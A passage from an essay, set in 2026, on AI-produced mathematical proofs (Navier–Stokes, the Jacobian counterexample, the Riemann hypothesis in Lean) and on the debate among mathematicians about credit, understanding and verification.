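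So mathematicians already cite explanations, at least when they build on them. But being cited for a blog post probably won't get anyone a job. Bessis had explained why in his April essay on the theorem economy. Under what he calls the honor code of mathematicians, the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems, while definitions count for nothing and exposition counts against its author. He thinks the code survived because it was useful. Theorems are either proved or not, which limits favouritism, and proving a hard theorem usually required a new concept, so rewarding the theorem rewarded the concept too.

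Bessis made his reputation by solving a classical problem, though he considers the definitions that made the solution possible to be his better work. He produced both, so the reward reached the right person. Claude and Alpöge settled the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture with three lines of algebra, and four days later Speyer supplied the concept that explains them, so in this case the reward might not have reached the right person.

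Bessis also warns that nobody will do the work of making AI's output usable. His example is Math Inc, which used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing in 200,000 lines of Lean. Volunteers had been working on the same project for years, and they would get little credit for turning the company's code into something other people could use. Many people volunteered to explain the Jacobian counterexample, but it was famous and very short. Tao, who followed it in August with *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026), also doesn't need credit for such work to get a job.

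In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) proposes giving explanations academic credit similar to what proofs of open problems have had. He means what he calls motivated explanations, which are any work, however technical, that answers the question "how would you think of that?" A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may start from a wrong idea and repair it, and it should also tell readers why the theorem was worth asking about. Sanderson makes mathematics videos for the public and admits that the proposal may look self-serving, but he is not asking for credit for popularization.

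Sanderson cites Timothy Gowers as an example of how the present system discourages such work. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, and said he felt freer to do this because he had a Fields Medal. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Gowers now wants to go further than Sanderson and give people who explain and integrate machine results more credit than those who generate them.

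### Ranking explanations

A committee can check whether a theorem is proved and who proved it first. Explanations have no such test, and Sanderson concedes that they will never have an equivalent of Lean. He suggests asking instead whether it is clear where each new idea comes from. Tao's post does well on most of its steps, since he says what problem the condition on a²e − abd + b²c solves before he imposes it. It does less well at the start, where he states that the counterexample can be built from multiplying polynomials without saying where that idea comes from. Two readers could probably agree on this assessment, so the test is usable.

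It will not rank every explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which products of variables occur in Alpöge's map but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao and Speyer account for the coefficients as well, so their explanations are clearly better. Choosing between those two is harder, because Tao's explanation needs less geometry but Speyer's led Gao to new examples. Committees have the same trouble with theorems, since Lean can confirm that two theorems are true but someone still has to judge which matters more.

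A committee could instead count the work that other people have built on an explanation. This would favour Speyer, but it would take years and would also favour people who already have an audience. Readers were waiting for Tao's post more eagerly than they would wait for a postdoc's.

Favouritism is a bigger danger if departments hire based on talks and conversation, as Etingof and Gerovitch propose. They would still use recommendation letters, but want them based on substantial personal contact. Candidates who speak fluently, or who studied near influential mathematicians, would benefit whether or not they understood more. Bessis would also accept more subjective judgement, although he credits the old code with protecting mathematics from it. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one young mathematician says their biggest worry is how mathematics will remain meritocratic.

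Committees could reduce the unfairness by giving every candidate the same task, such as a week to study a recent AI result that nobody has explained, followed by an hour of questions. Alpöge's map would have been a good choice. A candidate who noticed the three ways to split a cubic would have shown far more understanding than one who only multiplied out the determinant.

Guo's rule of subtracting whatever standard AI tools can reproduce would avoid these judgements for Alpöge's map, because a committee can run the tool and anyone can check whether a second map is also a counterexample. But if a model produces an explanation to compare with Speyer's, somebody has to decide whether it is as good. Guo would then have to make the same judgement that Sanderson's proposal requires, about the machine's work as well as the author's.

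### When AI writes the explanation

Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation of the counterexample, which he posted on July 20, a day before Tao. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Gao states that the main idea of his paper is his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. Etingof and Gerovitch also used ChatGPT to improve the exposition of their essay on what mathematicians should do in future.

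None of this matters to someone who just wants to understand the counterexample, but it matters a lot to Sanderson's proposal, because a reward for written explanations could lose its meaning just as the reward for proofs has. First Proof's referees found that AI systems hurried through the hard steps, so people may still be better at explaining. That advantage may not last long, because Sanderson's test is clear enough that a company could train a model to pass it.

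Guo writes that structural explanations can be worth more than solving a supplied problem. He also lists rewriting mathematical exposition among the strengths of AI, including filling in omitted steps and producing alternative presentations. These views are compatible as long as people find the explanations and machines only rewrite them, but that division already fails in the case of Jiang's comment. Under Guo's rule, nobody would get much credit for finding the counterexample, or for explaining it once a standard model could do the same.

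Etingof and Gerovitch have the best answer here, since they want to assess mathematicians rather than texts. They would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as much as any other, and would accept a doctoral thesis that proves no new results. A student who learned the tangent picture from a chatbot has still learned it, and an examiner can check this by changing the curve and asking what happens. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that departments will hire people for contributing to human understanding. It also estimates that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics for the first time takes three to five years of hard work. Better explanations might shorten that, but candidates would still have to absorb the mathematics themselves.

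This helps a committee decide whom to hire, but it doesn't explain why a university should pay for the post. One of the early-career researchers warns that the future of the discipline may not be up to mathematicians, whatever they say about understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematical expertise to a fire department, which society maintains because it cannot train one during a fire. The comparison is partly fair, since the people who explained Alpöge's map within four days already knew about resultants and tangent lines. However, a town can see the damage a fire would do, while very few people outside mathematics would have noticed if the map had stayed unexplained.

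## Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists' declaration

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids and carries a $1 million prize. The announcement made news around the world, whereas few people outside mathematics had noticed the Jacobian counterexample. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the field by using its famous problems as tests. Other mathematicians disagreed, and the two sides were soon arguing about what a solution is for.

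### How a fluid could reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Let u be the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. Then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

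The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. A second condition, ∇·u = 0, means that each piece keeps its volume. Without the viscosity term, these become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no friction.

Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup or singularity. Real water consists of molecules and can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. A simpler equation shows how a blowup can happen. If y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The term (u·∇)u can drive a fluid in a similar way, because it multiplies the velocity by the velocity's rate of change from place to place. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the motion.

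In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements:

| | In unlimited space | In space that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, the motion always stays smooth | A | B |
| For some smooth start and some smooth force, the motion breaks down | C | D |

A and C could both be true. Someone proving C may choose an external force, while A assumes there is none, so a fluid might break down under some force but never without one. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they write the problem, because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blowup occurs.

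For any motion that blows up, one could define f as whatever makes the equation balance, but f would then usually become infinite too. With a force added, y in the simple example grows at the rate y² + f. For y = 1/(1 − t)², the force has to be 2/(1 − t)³ − 1/(1 − t)⁴, which becomes infinite along with y. For y = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t), the infinite parts cancel, and the force is only −3 − (1 − t)². To prove C, one has to find a fluid motion in which the infinite parts cancel like this.

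### An approach from Madrid

Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked on forced blowups for years, while most of their field used computer simulations to look for a blowup. They build a motion out of infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, localized ripple, finer than the ones before. The coarser layers amplify it exponentially until it dominates the motion, just in time for the next ripple, and the fine layers hardly affect the coarse ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a force. The total force was not smooth, although the force for each layer was.

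Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this method about a year before the announcement, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. On August 15 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by August 22 they had a Lean-checked version. Buckmaster said the first proof a model gave them was the most horrendous he had ever read. They wanted to keep improving it, but word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Just before midnight on September 7, they published results for the Euler equations and two related systems, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers was "AI slop".

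He also wrote that the credit for the approach belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the job themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

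OpenAI announced its result 12 hours later. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, and its speed grows without limit. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. (For example, if a ball of radius r moves at speed 1/r, its energy is proportional to r³ × 1/r² = r, which gets smaller as the speed increases.) The construction proves statements C and D, which settles the official problem. Lean has checked the proof.

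OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its proof. On September 1, its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. After about 50 hours, almost 100 agents had found a blowup for the Euler equations without any force. The staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and used another AI program, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million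 dollars.

People therefore did more here than for the unit distance proof, although they do not seem to have supplied the mathematics. The paper again lists only "OpenAI" as its author. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that readers cannot tell from this who devised the strategy, who took the intermediate steps, and what the company's staff and agents each did. The complaint is more serious than it was in May because outsiders devised much of the strategy this time.

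A more serious accusation concerned the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting into OpenAI's products. Buckmaster raised the possibility that the company's researchers or agents had benefited from them, but said he did not know whether this had happened. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. In its own account, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. However, it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It also said that the proofs differ significantly.

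The choice of method is weak evidence that OpenAI used private drafts. It raised suspicion because so few people were working on forced blowups, but OpenAI says it assigned statements C and D to some of the agents, and those statements allow the solver to choose a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. However, only OpenAI can examine its training data, so outsiders cannot check what it says about the drafts.

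Nobody disputes that OpenAI started work because of the rumour, which led it to believe that somebody had already succeeded. Mathematicians are supposed to take care not to overtake colleagues who have nearly finished a proof. One of OpenAI's mathematicians answered an email from Buckmaster on September 3, but the company told him about its own proof only on September 6, after Lean had checked it. OpenAI says it then offered to publish at the same time and to recognize the pair's priority, because it thought they had also solved Navier–Stokes. The two sides describe these talks differently. OpenAI has since recognized the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a force, and does not intend to claim the prize.

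### The unforced equations in November

OpenAI's proof left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Many mathematicians regard this as the real problem. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that it can, on the same day that Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao listed that day's results by how well people had "digested" them. The table adds the two from September:

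| Blowup | Who proved it | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September | Checked in Lean, with a write-up that Buckmaster apologized for |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI, September | Checked in Lean, with a write-up |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI's agents, September; Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November | The November proof is readable and has a Lean version |
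| Navier–Stokes, no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November | Has a Lean version and a paper with a clear strategy, but still needs a proper write-up |

For the last result, a computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and the rest of the proof shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported a day later that the pair had not yet released the main numerical calculation, so others could not repeat it.

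Tao describes this as one of the routes experts expected to work. It is closer to the simulations of Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who found strong evidence of a blowup in a spinning cylinder in 2013, than to the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A fair history of the problem must therefore credit at least two groups who used very different methods.

### The proxy argument

The medallists published their declaration on September 11, after a week of discussion. Tao, who signed it, reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and regrets that they had no time to consult more widely, as the drafters of the Leiden Declaration did. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

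1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Until now, people could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas. Colleagues then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. A solution was therefore a good sign, or proxy, of better understanding.
4. AI companies treat the solutions themselves as the goal, because they want to demonstrate what their models can do.
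5. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone going through the process that used to lead to understanding.
6. So solutions no longer show that understanding has improved, and producing them ever faster may damage the process that improves it.

School exams follow the same pattern. Marks measure what pupils have learned as long as they prepare by learning. If pupils could buy the answers, their marks would rise, but the teacher could no longer tell what they knew. The medallists apply the word "misalignment" to the companies, but the term comes from AI safety, where it usually means that an AI system pursues something other than what people wanted.

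Step 6 contains two claims. The first is hard to deny, since in late August Alpöge and Buckmaster had a computer-checked proof that they were still struggling to make readable. The second claim, that the flood of solutions does damage, needs more support. The medallists support it with three points, about haste, attribution and the training of students.

The medallists say that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or worked out which ideas are new. Buckmaster's apology is good evidence of this, because he and Alpöge published early under pressure from a competitor. But the harm may be temporary. By November, they and Coiculescu had a readable proof of a harder result about the Euler equations. It would be more worrying if nobody went back to clean up the hurried papers.

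Authors who rush also fail to credit people whose ideas they used, as First Proof's referees found. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did get credit, but mainly because Buckmaster and Fefferman spoke up for them on a day when many people were paying attention. Someone who proves an obscure lemma can't count on that support. The medallists add that an AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. Mathematicians need some reason to take on that work.

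Supervisors often choose a problem because working on it will teach a student something. If a model can solve the problem overnight, the student may lose that problem. The economist Joshua Gans suggests in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that the student could ignore the solution and try anyway. She could learn from this, but she would not get a publication out of it, and a doctorate usually requires a new result. The harm to students therefore comes largely from how universities give credit, which they could change.

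Gans also points out that mathematicians set up the test themselves, with a million-dollar prize, and never excluded computers. He finds it odd that they had no such complaint in 2002, when Grigori Perelman solved another Millennium problem. But Perelman's case fits the medallists' account, because he understood his proof, and other mathematicians learned a great deal over the several years they spent working through it. The point about the prize is harder to answer, since rewarding the first correct proof encourages people to treat the proof as the goal. Gans also doubts that mathematicians can still learn much from old problems, because they have worked on them for so long. Navier–Stokes is a poor example of this, because Martínez-Zoroa introduced his new techniques in 2021.

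### Solving and understanding

By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign, and he rejects the first step of the argument. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a range of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a very important means of doing so, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means to that. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. He worries that the letter's message to the first group, which includes him, is that they have the wrong temperament.

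The objection is serious because the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy". Mathematicians who spent twenty years on a conjecture because they wanted to settle it would not recognize themselves in that description. Their position is, if anything, worse than that of the mathematicians the letter describes. Someone who wants to understand fluids can start by reading the machine's proof, but someone who wanted to solve the problem has lost the chance to do so and no longer needs understanding for that purpose. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He also suspects that most signatories care less about any individual's understanding than about what the community understands together.

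Gowers uses a story from his childhood to support the medallists' view that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. When teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. The story also gives Gans some support, because Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But Gowers did not know that, and he might have given up sooner if a chatbot had told him.

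Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but denies that understanding is a fixed thing for AI to threaten. His reply appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), and he makes several points:

- Mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding, and even of proof, many times. They went from geometric constructions to algebra, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs, and then to the classification of finite simple groups, which nobody can fully absorb.
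- They already use theorems whose proofs they have never digested. Everyone has to choose what to understand in depth, and a checked machine proof adds to the theorems they can build on.
- Interpreting a machine's proof may take many people, but this forces them to ask which parts are worth understanding.
- If a famous problem turns out to be easy for a machine, that is a discovery about the problem. Finding longitude at sea once took great ingenuity, and nobody mourns that skill now that we have GPS.

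The history supports him. People who rejected the four colour proof in 1976 because they couldn't check it by hand would have to give up much of today's mathematics. His second point also describes how most mathematicians work. But a machine proof may have no human author to ask, whereas each page of the classification had one. The comparison with GPS has a similar weakness. A sailor only wants to know her position, which GPS gives her, but engineers still understand the satellites and can repair them. He and the medallists disagree about whether mathematicians are more like the sailor or the engineers.

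M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they blame the wrong people. Departments count papers, journals compete for results, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He also thinks it was naive to expect corporations to share mathematicians' goals. In his view, 25 Fields medallists wasted a rare chance to push for new ways of rewarding mathematicians.

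### Litt's plan for a world with better machines

Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, goes further in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), arguing that mathematicians have no agreed goal. They have measured success mainly by theorems, and Litt uses a thought experiment to show the flaw in this. A computer could derive consequences from the axioms of set theory for ever, without regard for what they mean. It would keep proving theorems, but nobody would think it was doing what mathematicians do.

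Litt then supposes that the machine is very clever, picks the questions people care about and writes beautiful explanations. He thinks human mathematicians would still have a job, because the machine's answers would not by themselves produce understanding in people. If anything, society would need more mathematicians, since there would be more to understand. He acknowledges that this depends on society wanting people to understand mathematics.

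He disagrees with the medallists mainly about the cause, which he thinks is the technology rather than how the companies behave. If OpenAI had waited a year, cited everyone and published a beautifully written proof, the complaints about haste and attribution would disappear. But the solution would still be a poor sign of what people understood, and a student could still lose her problem to a machine. Better conduct would therefore remove some of the harms the declaration describes, but not the one central to its argument.

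Litt therefore wants a plan that works even if AI becomes better than people at every part of mathematics. He advises against rewarding people for whatever models currently do badly, such as asking questions or building theories, because models improve faster than universities change. In August, in his talk *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) at a meeting held by OpenAI, he had described a future in which mathematical progress stalls despite superhuman AI. He believes this could happen by default if academic mathematics fails to adapt, though he did not predict that it would.

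### The October release

On September 21, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It did not publish the proofs at once, so other mathematicians could spend months on a problem without knowing whether the company had already solved it.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead created a group independent of any company and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. It offers advice to any AI company whose models may have a large effect on mathematics, but cannot make decisions for the company. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer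 (2026) writes that OpenAI approached the mathematicians in response to the declaration, and that members are unpaid and may criticize OpenAI in public as long as they respect confidentiality.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results and received over 600 replies. It published its advice on September 29 in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use, then explains how to release results if they continue. Its members want human understanding to remain part of publication, even when the person who typed the prompt cannot understand the proof, check it or take responsibility for it.

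On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 files, including the 372 papers that Leech and colleagues examined. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of claiming legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring the group's main request. Mathematicians had founded the association a month earlier to defend mathematics as a human activity and keep it independent of corporate interests. They had started planning the association before the Navier–Stokes announcement, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

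That accusation conflates the group's opposition to testing problems on private models with its separate advice on how to release the results. OpenAI had obtained at least 100 of its results before the group published anything. Withholding them would not have undone the tests, and it would have kept other people working on solved problems. So the release alone does not show that OpenAI ignored the group, although OpenAI would have ignored it by continuing to test after September 29, if it did so.

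The association's complaint about the number of files is stronger. An expert who needed a week for each of the 372 papers would take more than seven years to read them all. Many experts can share the reading, but few will know the field of any given paper, and they have their own research to do. A slower release would have given them more time to find the important ideas, but it would also have left more people waiting for results that OpenAI already had.

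### Facts and values

Some of these disputes are about facts. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could probably find out much more than the public knows about whether private drafts contributed to its proof. The medallists' warning that rapid solutions could destroy "fertile ground" is a testable prediction. In a year or two, somebody could count how many of the October papers other mathematicians have explained, simplified or used, and check whether students still enter the fields the papers cover. The quick explanations of the Jacobian counterexample give some reason for hope, but that was one short formula, and OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once.

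Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same information. A survey could count the mathematicians who mainly want solutions and those who mainly want understanding, but it could not show that either group was wrong. Nguyen calls understanding a luxury in some sense, while the medallists call it the primary goal. They could agree on exactly what a proof does for its readers and still disagree about whether that is enough.

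OpenAI admits what it did, so the dispute over the rumour is also about values. Mathematicians who follow the informal code think OpenAI should have given Buckmaster and Alpöge time to finish. Someone who cares mainly about getting the answer soon could reply that the world had a solution to Navier–Stokes within a week.

The association complains that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", which raises the question of who may decide which problems to solve. No one owns an open problem, and Perelman did not ask permission either. The association therefore needs to show that OpenAI's work does harm that Perelman's did not, such as using up experts' time or taking problems away from students. How much harm it does is a factual question, but whether faster answers are worth that harm depends on what people value. People outside mathematics also have an interest in the decision,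 because they may use the results and their taxes pay for much of the research.

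## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof of 17 million lines

The Navier–Stokes proofs came with papers, some of them hurried. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 consisted only of Lean code. It was too long for anyone to read, and Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around it. Other people established within a day that it was correct.

### The zeta function and the primes

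For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p, so the function carries information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all these other points have real part ½.

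The zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from the estimate. Near x, about one number in log x is prime, which gives an estimate of about 78,628 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498, a difference of 130. Each zero adds a wave to this error, and the wave grows faster with x if the zero has a larger real part. If the hypothesis is true, the error is less than (√x log x)/(8π) once x is above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

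### What Alpöge released

People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean instead of a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that help mathematicians count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge had also tried to produce an ordinary document, which he did not post. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

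Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces most of Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is 0 at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but if each zero is repeated ten times, it has at most ten different ones. Mathematicians call this repetition multiplicity and detect it with derivatives. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both 0 at x = 3. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it was hard to see how to apply the same method to them.

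Alpöge writes that he and Claude were combining two ideas that had worked in a toy problem, and that he guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, the chain has √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. There were dozens of such moments, and Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

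If this is accurate, a person chose the direction and the model found much of the argument. Alpöge contributed more to this proof than anyone at OpenAI contributed to the unit distance proof, where the prompt contained no mathematical hint. But outsiders have little besides his word for how he and Claude divided the work, and he works for the company that sells Claude. His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, when it ends with the generalized hypothesis. It starts with a determinant that Mowshowitz traces to an OpenAI announcement on the first day, so a rival company deserves some credit as well. The note thanks 17 people by name without describing what each did, and Alpöge promises to credit them properly in a later paper.

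Anthropic had been more patient in August, when Claude found a new result about the zeta function after being asked to resolve the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined that work to understand it and see how it related to earlier research. In November Alpöge published before he had mastered the proof. Terence Tao's rule, that authors should be able to give an expert talk on a result before they publish it, would have required him to wait, possibly for months. Meanwhile, other people would have kept working on a solved problem, including Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript towards a different proof and admits that it is far from ready. Alpöge's decision to release checked code and admit that he had not mastered it seems reasonable, as long as he does write the explanation.

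### A day of checking

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had listed on Xena four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI: whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Code of this size is hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

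In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 21, 2026), the people who maintain the software answered yes to all four questions. By then, dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported file. That file contains the proof as plain data, so a malicious program hidden in the source files could not interfere with the checkers that read the export.

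Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, compiled all the files, listed the axioms and had Lean's kernel check everything again. He also ran nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote separately from the kernel (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas the theorems depend on and found no errors. At MIT, nanoda took 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two older checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted it.

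Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company behind the proof. This would be worrying if readers had to rely on Claude's summary, but both men published their files, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without Claude.

On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. At 50 lines to a page it would fill about 1,500 pages, somewhat more than Aschbacher and Smith's work on the quasithin groups. A more readable version has 300,000 lines. Most of the 17 million lines were therefore due to how Claude and Alpöge first wrote the proof, not to the mathematics. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the compact version, and all accepted it after five hours.

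A reader who accepts the theorem based on these checks must trust that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it, that the code uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and that the checkers accept only valid proofs.

### Reading the statement

Mathlib had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. The whole definition is in the left column:

| Lean | Meaning |
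|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | "RiemannHypothesis" is a name for this statement: |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1),` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) tests what each condition does by removing it. Without the condition that excludes negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The condition that s is not 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, but mathlib's construction gives it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version left this condition out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg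 pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference.

The word "riemannZeta" stands for a longer construction, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A reader can trust this construction without studying it, because Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, by a standard theorem of complex analysis.

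Few theorems are this easy to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions, nearly twice as many as the classification of finite simple groups. Even short statements can be wrong. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

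Nobody could prove that false statement, so the greater danger, as with the classification, is a statement that is true but too weak. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with some Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily be misled.

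The generalized hypothesis needs slightly more care, because Alpöge's release contains its own statements of it. One of them covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also allowed 0, because some L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. All the statements together come to about twenty lines.

### The axioms

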